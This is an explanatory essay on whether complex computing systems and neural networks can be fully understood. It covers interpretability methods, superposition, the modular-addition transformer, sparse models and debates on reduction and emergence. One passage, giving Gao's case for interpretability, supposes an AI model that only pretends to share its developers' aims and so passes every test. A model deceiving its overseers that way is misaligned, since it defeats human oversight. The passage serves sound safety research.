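# Whether complex computing systems, including neural networks, can be fully understood

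## What it would mean to understand a computing system completely

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from numbers set by an automatic training procedure, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Today's chatbots run on neural networks with billions of these numbers. Anyone with a copy of such a network can read or change any of the numbers and compute the output for a given input, but nobody can fully explain why the network answers as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal parts and how they cause its behaviour. Its researchers are looking for such an explanation, and people in and around the field disagree about how complete it could be.

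Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat it as a paradox that researchers know a neural network completely at its lowest formal level but still do not understand it. In most sciences, instruments limit what researchers can observe. A biologist, for example, cannot watch every reaction in a cell. An interpretability researcher can measure a network exactly, repeat experiments on it, and alter any internal quantity at any moment.

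The same question arises for systems that people designed, such as a processor or an operating-system kernel (the core program that shares a computer's hardware among all other programs). The parts of such systems have known purposes, so a small designed circuit is a good place to sort out what "understand", "lowest level" and "completely" could mean.

### Inside a neural network

A neuron in a neural network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers that the neurons compute are called activations, and they change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The activations of a layer with *d* neurons form a list of *d* numbers, which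 researchers treat as a point in a space of *d* dimensions.

Most language models are transformers, a design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add to it. Attention heads move information between tokens, while blocks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, here without some normalising steps:

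$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

The sum lets a researcher ask what each component contributed, but the contributions are not independent, because every component computes its own from what the earlier ones wrote.

Single activations rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of some concept and causally affect the behaviour tied to that concept. For example, a feature for the colour blue would activate strongly on text about blue things, and increasing its activation would make the model more likely to write about them. The concept may be one that people have no word for.

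The usual explanation for why networks don't have one neuron per feature is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three features. Each feature can have its own direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a measurement along its own direction gives 1, and a measurement along either of the others gives −0.5, which a neuron that zeroes negative totals will discard. When two features are present together, each measures only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together, but at least one neuron responds to all three. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called "polysemantic". Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise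 when there are enough neurons for every feature. The main tool for separating such mixtures is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Formally, it is a subgraph of the whole computation's graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. To test whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, which means they remove it or replace its activations with others, and see what changes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three tests for whether activations represent a property, the second of which relies on ablation. The activations must carry information about the property, removing that information must make the network do worse at its task, and inserting it for an input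 that lacks the property must make the network treat that input as having it.

### A four-bit adder at three levels

David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, argued that a device that processes information needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical material that carries out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to a calculator working out 89 + 12. The computation is addition. The representation could be decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and each choice calls for different steps. The machinery could be cogs or silicon.

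We can follow every step in a smaller device. A four-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 15, each written as four binary digits, and returns their sum in five digits. If the numbers are 11 and 6, the adder receives 1011 and 0110.

Physically, the adder is a few dozen or a few hundred transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, connected so that the voltages on eight input wires determine the voltages on five output wires. A high voltage represents 1 and a low voltage represents 0. A complete description at this level would give the voltage at each point on the chip over time, but would not include the numbers being added.

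One level up, the transistors form logic gates, and the gates perform the procedure children learn for decimal addition, adding one column at a time from the right and carrying when necessary. Each column receives three digits, one from each number and one carried from the column before. Its result digit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and it carries a 1 to the next column if at least two are.

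| Column | From 11 | From 6 | Carry in | Result | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Reading the result column from bottom to top, with the last carry in front, gives 10001, which is binary for 17. At the computational level, the complete explanation is that the device adds and 11 + 6 = 17.

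Strictly, the carrying procedure is distinct from the gates that implement it. Marr allowed for this distinction in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, where he counted four levels and gave the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms its own level. The analyst chooses how many levels to use.

Someone who had never heard of addition could still describe the adder by recording its output for every pair of inputs. Each input has 16 possible values, so the full table has 256 rows. The rule "output = *a* + *b*" replaces them all with one line. For an adder that takes 32-bit numbers, the table grows to $2^{64}$ rows, about 18 billion billion, while the rule stays the same length.

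Ablation works here too. Holding the wire that takes the carry from the twos column to the fours column at 0 makes 11 + 6 come out as 13. Over the full table, 96 rows come out exactly 4 too low and the other 160 do not change. An experimenter could work out from that pattern what the wire is for without seeing the design.

### What "bottom layer" can mean

People who ask whether explanation has a bottom layer sometimes mean the physical or arithmetical level on which everything else rests. For the adder, this is the voltages, or the electrons behind them. For a network, it is usually the multiplications and additions that involve the weights, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that researchers know essentially all there is to know formally about this arithmetic. What a chip computes can differ slightly from the arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different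 order can give a slightly different total.

Others mean the smallest parts that carry meaning. In the adder, these are the wires for single digits and carries. The wire out of the twos column, for example, stands for "carry a four". A single transistor inside a gate has no arithmetic meaning, although the gate fails without it. Nobody has settled what the corresponding parts of a neural network are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither neurons nor attention heads are suitable, since both respond to unrelated things, and that some representations may spread over several layers. Features are the leading candidates, but researchers cannot read them directly from the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them.

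A third meaning, and the most demanding, is an explanation with no remainder, where the remainder is whatever part of a system's behaviour or activations the explanation does not account for. Addition accounts for every row of the adder's table, but not for the outputs that appear while the carries are still travelling. If all the wires start at 0 and every gate is equally slow, the outputs for 11 + 6 read 13, then 9, then 1, before they settle at 17. Explaining those intermediate values requires the gates and their delays. Whether they count as a remainder depends on what the explanation was supposed to explain. An engineer who wants to know how fast the chip can run needs the lower level, but an accountant does not.

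### What "complete" can mean

One standard of completeness is predicting every output. The 256-row table meets it, but so does a second copy of the device. Similarly, a second copy of a neural network predicts the original's outputs without helping anyone understand it. Sharkey and colleagues rule out such copies by defining understanding of a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical ends such as controlling it.

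Stating the mechanism is a stricter standard than predicting the outputs. Engineers also build "carry-lookahead" adders, which have the same input-output table but work out the carries in parallel instead of passing them from column to column. An explanation in which the carry travels column by column would predict every output of such a chip but be wrong about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a real case in which a small transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) by a method that its outputs alone would never have suggested, based on Fourier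 transforms, which break a signal into waves.

A correct description of a mechanism may still be more than a person can grasp, so being understandable is a separate standard from being correct. An explanation compresses many observations into something shorter from which one could recover them. But not every compression is an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also accept that a network might rely on "alien concepts" that people could never grasp. They hope that few or none of these matter, but they present this explicitly as a conjecture.

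Each standard has a version "in principle" and a version "in practice", and much apparent disagreement comes from confusing the two. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of its outputs for every 20-token prompt would have about $10^{94}$ rows. The table exists in principle, as a mathematical object, but nobody will ever write it down. For mechanisms, "in principle" means that a correct statement exists, and "in practice" means that someone could find it with the time and computing power available. For grasping, "in principle" means that people with unlimited patience, good notes and good teachers could understand the system, and "in practice" means that an engineer with a deadline could.

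### Reduction and emergence

Explanatory reduction explains a whole by its parts and their interactions, which is different from claiming that the whole consists only of those parts. Hardly anyone doubts that a neural network consists of arithmetic, but the arithmetic may or may not explain what the network does. The adder has a short explanatory reduction. In column *i*, counting from zero, the gates ensure that $a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 2c_{i+1}$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the input digits, $s_i$ is the result digit, $c_i$ is the carry in and $c_{i+1}$ is the carry out. When each column's equation is multiplied by $2^i$ and all four are added, every carry between columns appears once on each side and cancels. Since no carry enters the first column, this leaves $A + B = S + 16c_4$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two inputs, $S$ is the number formed by the four result digits and $c_4$ is the final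 carry. This derives the rule of addition from the behaviour of the parts without using any row of the table, and it works for any number of columns.

Weak emergence is large-scale behaviour that follows from the parts but can be derived only by simulating them. Bedau (1997) introduces this definition in *Weak Emergence*. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The five-cell "glider" returns to its own shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so its whole future on an empty grid is easy to predict. The "R pentomino", also five cells, throws out debris and gliders in all directions, and Bedau knew of no way to learn whether it grows for ever except to run it. It settles after 1,103 steps. Behaviour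 is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense only if no other derivation exists, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records the objection that a concept defined by what can be derived concerns only our knowledge. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term differently in *Varieties of Emergence*, where a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level.

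Strong emergence is large-scale behaviour that does not follow from the parts even in principle, so someone who knew every fact about the lower level and could reason without limit still could not deduce it. In the version Bedau describes, a strongly emergent property also acts directly on the parts, and its influence is more than the sum of their effects on one another. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes weak from strong emergence by whether each is compatible with physicalism, the doctrine that everything is physical. If the lower level is physical, weak emergence is compatible with physicalism and strong emergence is not.

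### Six views

Researchers and philosophers have taken six main positions on whether anyone could understand such systems completely. Some hold that a trained network can be fully reverse-engineered, an aim that Barez and colleagues call "ambitious" interpretability. A second group holds that complex systems are explained at higher levels, which have regularities that studying the parts will not reveal. A third thinks people can understand the training process, meaning the data, the objective and the learning rule, but expects no comparable account of the trained network. A fourth holds that, according to results in logic and the theory of computation, no general method can answer certain questions about programs, however good the tools become. A fifth denies that explanation has a single bottom level and holds that what counts as basic depends on the question. The sixth holds that partial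 understanding is the right goal and judges an explanation by whether it is good enough for its purpose.

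## The view that a network can be fully reverse-engineered

Reverse-engineering a device means working out its design from the finished object. Someone who had only the transistors of the four-bit adder could group them into gates, notice which wires carry a digit to the next column, and work out that the circuit adds numbers. According to the most ambitious of the six views, people can do the same for a trained neural network. On this view, a network contains parts with identifiable functions, researchers can find those parts, and descriptions of the parts together explain everything important about the network.

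The hope of fully reverse-engineering a network is older than the term "mechanistic interpretability". Barez and colleagues connect it to work in the 1990s that extracted small machines from recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one symbol at a time. Each extracted machine worked step by step and had a fixed number of states. By 2016 other researchers, inspecting the neurons of recurrent networks by hand, had found individual ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although nobody had trained them to do so.

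### Features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the view its modern form as three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in the activations. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand rigorously. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The essay calls all three claims speculative and compares them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong.

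Most of the evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its early layers contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues tested this interpretation in seven ways. When they generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, its response gradually faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also replaced the learned weights with ones they set by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. This last test is the hardest to pass by luck, because weights based on a wrong explanation would probably not produce a working detector. However, the original neurons had many small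 weights whose role nobody understood, and the tests could not rule out that the neurons also respond to something else that rarely appears.

The circuit behind a curve detector is easy to picture. A grid of 25 weights connects the neuron to a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer, and the large positive weights lie along the shape of a curve. The later neuron therefore responds when the earlier one has found short pieces of curve in the right places. In later layers, the same network has two mirrored pathways for dog heads, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and both feed neurons that respond to a dog's head in either direction. The researchers were surprised that training had found this orderly solution, since a cruder one, such as looking for a jumble of fur, eyes and snout, could have worked.

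Olah and colleagues' example of a car shows a difficulty for this programme. One neuron in a fairly late layer detects cars cleanly by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is called superposition, and it makes circuits much harder to read because when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations between meanings. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers would either find a way to separate such neurons into pure features or learn to train networks that do not mix features.

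They had only anecdotal evidence for universality. Four well-known vision networks all contained curve detectors and neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. The other two claims could be true without universality, but a lot of the value of reverse engineering depends on it. If features recur, researchers can compile something like a periodic table of them and use it on each new network. Otherwise, they have to redo most of the work for every release.

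All of these findings concern small pieces of a network. Olah and colleagues suggest that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole model's behaviour into statements about its circuits. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, expresses a related hope that larger structures will become visible once researchers have a secure understanding of the low level. It notes that the early work on vision had already found "motifs", patterns of connection that recur throughout a network. But the vision work supported the move from pieces to the whole less than any other part of the programme, since it never explained everything that even a small network did.

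### Why aim at full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives two arguments for trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. One compares interpretability to fixing software. A programmer looking for a fault can add lines that print a few values while the program runs. Each run gives a little information, which usually fits several explanations of the fault. A debugger pauses the program and lets the programmer inspect everything inside it, and people who switch to one often discover that they had been making several false assumptions. Testing an AI model from the outside is like printing values. It works worst when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example when a model that shares its developers' aims and one that only pretends to would both pass every test.

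Gao's other argument concerns future AI, which will probably differ a great deal from today's models. Methods for controlling it therefore have to work outside the conditions in which people developed them. Researchers can't tell when a method will stop working unless they know why it works. If they do, they can check whether those reasons still hold in the new system, or at least get a warning before the method fails. Gao also expects understanding to accumulate, so fully understanding a small language model would teach researchers what to look for in the next larger one.

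These arguments concern the value of complete understanding and give no reason to think it is possible. Gao grants that it may be impossible, but he thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify the risk of trying. Evidence about whether it is feasible has to come from networks that people have actually reverse-engineered.

### A transformer that adds on a circle

The best-known success involves a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of inputs. It soon memorised those pairs but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the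 training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late generalisation "grokking".

The network does not carry digits. It places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a whole number $k$, let

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The network's first set of weights, the embedding, turns an input $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. With $k = 14$, adding 1 to $a$ moves the point through 14/113 of a full turn, or about 45 degrees. After 113 steps the point has gone round exactly 14 times and is back where it began, just as counting modulo 113 returns to its starting number after 113 steps. The trained network does this for five values of $k$ at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

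The attention heads and the MLP neurons then multiply these values together. Two identities from school trigonometry turn the products into the position of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

At this point the network has the angle of $a+b$ on each circle, but it has to output a number. It does so by giving a score to every candidate answer $c$ from 0 to 112. A further identity supplies the score:

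$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For any given $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants, so the network can store them as weights in its last stage. That stage can only multiply by fixed numbers and add, which is enough for this calculation.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 50 and the candidate 37, $a+b-c$ is 113, and $w_k \times 113$ is exactly $k$ turns, so all five waves give the right answer a score of 1. A single wave would not separate it well from the other candidates. With $k = 14$, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, and 113 would make a whole turn. The other waves give high scores to different wrong candidates. When the network adds the waves, only the right answer has a peak in all of them. The table gives the scores for 100 + 50 if all five waves count equally.

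| Candidate answer | Wave with k = 14 alone | Sum of all five waves |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores above 53, so the right one scores far higher than any other. In the real network, the five waves have somewhat different strengths.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding to see which waves it contained. Only six frequencies had any appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the MLP neurons to the output scores with an error of less than 0.55%. The sine or cosine of $w(a+b)$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations along each direction. Of the 512 neurons, 433 behaved approximately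 like a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

The ablations are stronger evidence because they show what the network depends on. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, the measure of error used in training. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

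The network improved when the researchers removed the rest, which is impressive but also means that the explanation is simpler than the network. The five waves account for 95% of the variance in the output scores, and 79 neurons did not fit the simple description well. The paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm is fair if it refers to how the network gets its answers right, but the explanation does not fully account for every number the network produces.

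The account also explained grokking, although nobody had developed it for that purpose. Once the researchers knew which frequencies mattered, they could measure how much the network relied on them at each stage of training. The circuit grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. A standard training penalty on large weights then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped. This analysis, a small example of what Gao wants from a debugger, revealed the cause of a change that would have looked sudden and unexplained from the outputs alone.

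Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that the task needs only one circuit, that larger models use many more on far harder problems, and that the analysis took a great deal of work by hand. Other networks can learn a different method for the same sum, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts, so researchers have to check each network separately. Researchers have since used reverse-engineered explanations like this one to prove guarantees about small networks.

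Multiplication modulo 113 at first seemed to have no such neat explanation. When researchers looked at networks that multiply, they found all the frequencies present instead of a handful, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), all those frequencies appeared because the researchers had used a Fourier transform suited to addition. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵, which leaves the remainder 17. When the analysis treats each number according to its exponent, called its discrete logarithm, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups. This is encouraging for people who believe in full reverse engineering, because a network that looks unreadable may become readable under the right description.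 However, researchers can't tell from the unreadable version whether such a description exists.

### Networks built to be readable

No branch of mathematics fits language models so well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried the other option that Olah and colleagues had mentioned, and trained language models in a way that discourages the mixing of features. They started with an ordinary dense model, in which almost every weight is in use. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every part of the model to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is left. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so spreading one concept over many neurons uses connections that the model needs elsewhere.

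The models learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each one, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could perform the task while every other part stayed frozen at its average activation. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

One task is to close a string, which is text that a Python programmer puts between quotation marks. The closing quote must be the same kind as the opening one, single or double. The circuit works in two steps. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotes by becoming positive on an opening quote of either kind, and another records the type by becoming positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. The second step happens in an attention head in a much later layer. Attention heads match a "query" from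 the current token against a "key" from each earlier token, and copy a "value" from the tokens that match. In this head, the quote detector supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value. At the end of the string, the head matches the opening quote and copies its type, which the model uses to choose the closing quote. The complete diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where each edge is a single weight.

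A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that the model would fail in two ways. A very long nested list should dilute the average until the model omits the second bracket, and an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the model add an extra one. Both kinds of input caused the predicted errors. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the two kinds of model may solve the problem in a similar way. Sharkey and colleagues judge understanding by prediction, and by that standard these results are better evidence of understanding than the diagram of the string circuit.

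The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those the same search found in dense models that were equally good at predicting code. Gao also compares them with a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early language model. That circuit identifies indirect objects. Given "When Anna and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". The circuit included more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and Wang and colleagues did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao says a behaviour of roughly similar complexity takes about half a dozen channels and neurons in the sparse models. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, whereas OpenAI's researchers trained new ones specifically to be interpretable.

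A weight-sparse model is easier to read than a dense model of the same ability, but it requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Part of this gap is permanent, because computer chips multiply full blocks of numbers quickly and gain little speed when most of the numbers are scattered zeros. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits more readable but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a competitive model or to explain one completely.

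They have a tentative way to apply the approach to existing models. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In one trial, they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second trial, on a different task, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that, at least for quotes, the dense model uses the signal found in the sparse model.

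Even in the sparse models, the explanations are narrower than the diagrams suggest. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of its nodes keep the same meaning across ordinary code. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, choosing them because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts still spread over several nodes, and the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test of faithfulness.

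*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) analyzed single weights. In weight-sparse models, a substantial share of the non-zero weights could be explained individually. The same procedure did not give comparable results on dense models, including Pythia-70m, a small language model trained in the usual way. Present evidence therefore suggests that interpreting single weights can work, but only in networks trained to allow it.

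### Explanatory Optimism and alien concepts

Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models may carry out complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, no improvement in tools would change that. Anyone who expects full reverse engineering to succeed must assume that this rarely or never happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and give a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains "implicit explanatory knowledge", within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak version holds that people can understand most of its important behaviour.

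Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "implicit explanatory knowledge" to mean internal structure that amounts to an explanation of how the system gets from its inputs to its outputs, as the circles do in the network that adds. A network may also contain memorised answers and unreliable rules of thumb, which need not explain anything interesting. The people in their principle have plenty of time, good explanations, notes and other aids to thought. The two borrow the idea of a complexity class by analogy from the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not say where the threshold would be or what the classes are, so nobody can test the principle precisely.

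Concepts that are alien to people would threaten the full reverse-engineering of a network only if people could not understand them after every effort at translation, and only if the network's behaviour depended on them. A machine may well use concepts that people do not have, but people could learn many of them. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 compare fine texture on one side with smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected this feature and were confused by it at first, but it no longer seemed strange once they realised that it helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

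Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true. They ask others to make it precise and prove or refute it, and they think a convincing case against even the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on. The successes so far give the principle some support, since the networks' methods for both kinds of modular arithmetic looked foreign until someone found the right description. But trigonometry and discrete logarithms were in textbooks long before anyone trained these networks. The researchers had to recognise a known idea in an unfamiliar place, which is easier than forming an idea nobody has had.

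## The view that complex systems are explained from higher levels

The researchers who reverse-engineered the adding network began with its weights and activations and worked up to an algorithm. People who study weather or economies usually look first for quantities that describe the whole system, such as air pressure or the unemployment rate, and for rules that connect them. Some AI researchers think large networks should be studied this way too, because studying the parts, however carefully, would not reveal the regularities that matter.

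### Knowing the laws without being able to build from them

Anderson (1972) gave the best-known argument for this view in *More Is Different*. Anderson, a solid-state physicist, accepted that all ordinary matter, including brains, obeys the same few basic laws. But he rejected what he called the "constructionist" hypothesis, which people often infer from this, that someone who knows the laws could reconstruct the rest of the world from them. Scientists may be able to trace a crystal's behaviour down to the basic laws and still be unable to derive that behaviour from them.

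Anderson's main example starts with ammonia. The molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively, so the molecule should have a negative end and a positive end. This seemed odd to him as a student, because his professor was proving that no such object could exist. The basic laws treat a molecule and its mirror image alike. In quantum mechanics, any state that stays the same over time must share that symmetry, and a pyramid with its negative end pointing up does not.

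The ammonia molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. The nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunnelling, and the pyramid then points the other way. The state that stays the same over time is an equal mixture of the two pyramids, in which the charges balance.

Bigger objects do not invert like this. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape as ammonia but heavier atoms, and Anderson reported that nobody had seen it invert at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts. Some crystals have a positive and a negative end and would not reverse within the age of the universe, even though the reversed state has exactly the same energy. Physicists call this a broken symmetry, because the crystal lacks a symmetry that the laws governing it have. Someone who reasoned only from the symmetry of the laws would wrongly expect a balanced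 mixture of the two states. To predict what is observed, a physicist has to treat the crystal as an object with a direction.

Anderson challenged readers to predict ammonia's inversion from quantum mechanics without picturing the molecule as a pyramid, even though no unchanging state of the molecule has that shape. He also pointed to superconductivity, in which a material carries electric current without resistance. Physicists had all the laws needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did.

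That delay shows how much an explanation can depend on finding the right concept. But physicists did eventually find the explanation, and it was about electrons. Anderson thought that building up from the parts was all but impossible but that taking a system apart was often fruitful, and he gave the reduction of genetics to biochemistry as an example. An interpretability researcher has the finished network and can watch what it does, so tracing a known behaviour down to the weights is a case of taking a system apart. Anderson's argument works well against anyone who hopes to deduce what a network will do from its weights alone. It has much less force against the researchers who explained how a network does modular addition, since they knew the task and could draw on Fourier analysis.

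### Wings, quarks and gas

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and reasoning, argues in *Reductionism* (2008) that levels exist only in people's descriptions. An engineer's model of a Boeing 747 represents airflow, lift and wings but not quarks, although the aircraft consists of quarks. Yudkowsky argues that a model of every quark, if anyone could run it, would predict the flight better than the engineer's model, even though it had no separate entry for wings. In his view, the aircraft itself has only one level, and people describe it at higher levels because they can't compute with anything more detailed.

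Readers replied that nobody can build the quark-level model, so nobody can test the claim about its accuracy. One added that something about the world must make the simpler model work so well. We know the reason in the case of a gas.

Suppose $N$ molecules of mass $m$ fly about in a cubic box with sides of length $L$. A molecule that moves towards one wall at speed $v$ hits that wall every $2L/v$ seconds and gives it $2mv$ of momentum each time, so its average push is $mv^2/L$. Adding up the pushes of all the molecules and dividing by the wall's area, $L^2$, gives the pressure:

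$$P = \frac{N m \overline{v^2}}{V}$$

Here $V$ is the volume of the box and the bar means an average over the molecules. Temperature $T$ measures the average energy of this motion, with $m\overline{v^2} = kT$ for a fixed constant $k$. Substituting gives the gas law, $PV = NkT$, which experimenters had found by measurement. This is the same kind of explanatory reduction as the one for the adder, and it doesn't require knowing where any particular molecule goes.

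The derivation also lets a reductionist predict where the gas law will fail, because it relies on the assumptions that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false in a cold, dense gas, so the law becomes inaccurate, and eventually the gas turns to liquid. Someone who had measured only warm, thin gases would have had no warning of this. But one of Yudkowsky's readers, citing the physicist Robert Laughlin, used gases to make the opposite point. The theory of gases hardly changed when physicists stopped picturing atoms as hard balls and began to treat them as quantum objects. Most facts about atoms make no difference to a gas's pressure, so people could have a good theory of gases before they had a good theory of atoms.

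### The case against starting with neurons

Hendrycks and Hiscott apply the higher-level view to AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere and that few psychologists explain a person by adding up the contributions of neurons. Like the atmosphere and the brain, an AI model has a huge number of parts with many weak connections. People often cannot say why they chose one parking space over another, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model's reasoning follows steps a person could grasp. They also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into something a human mind can hold.

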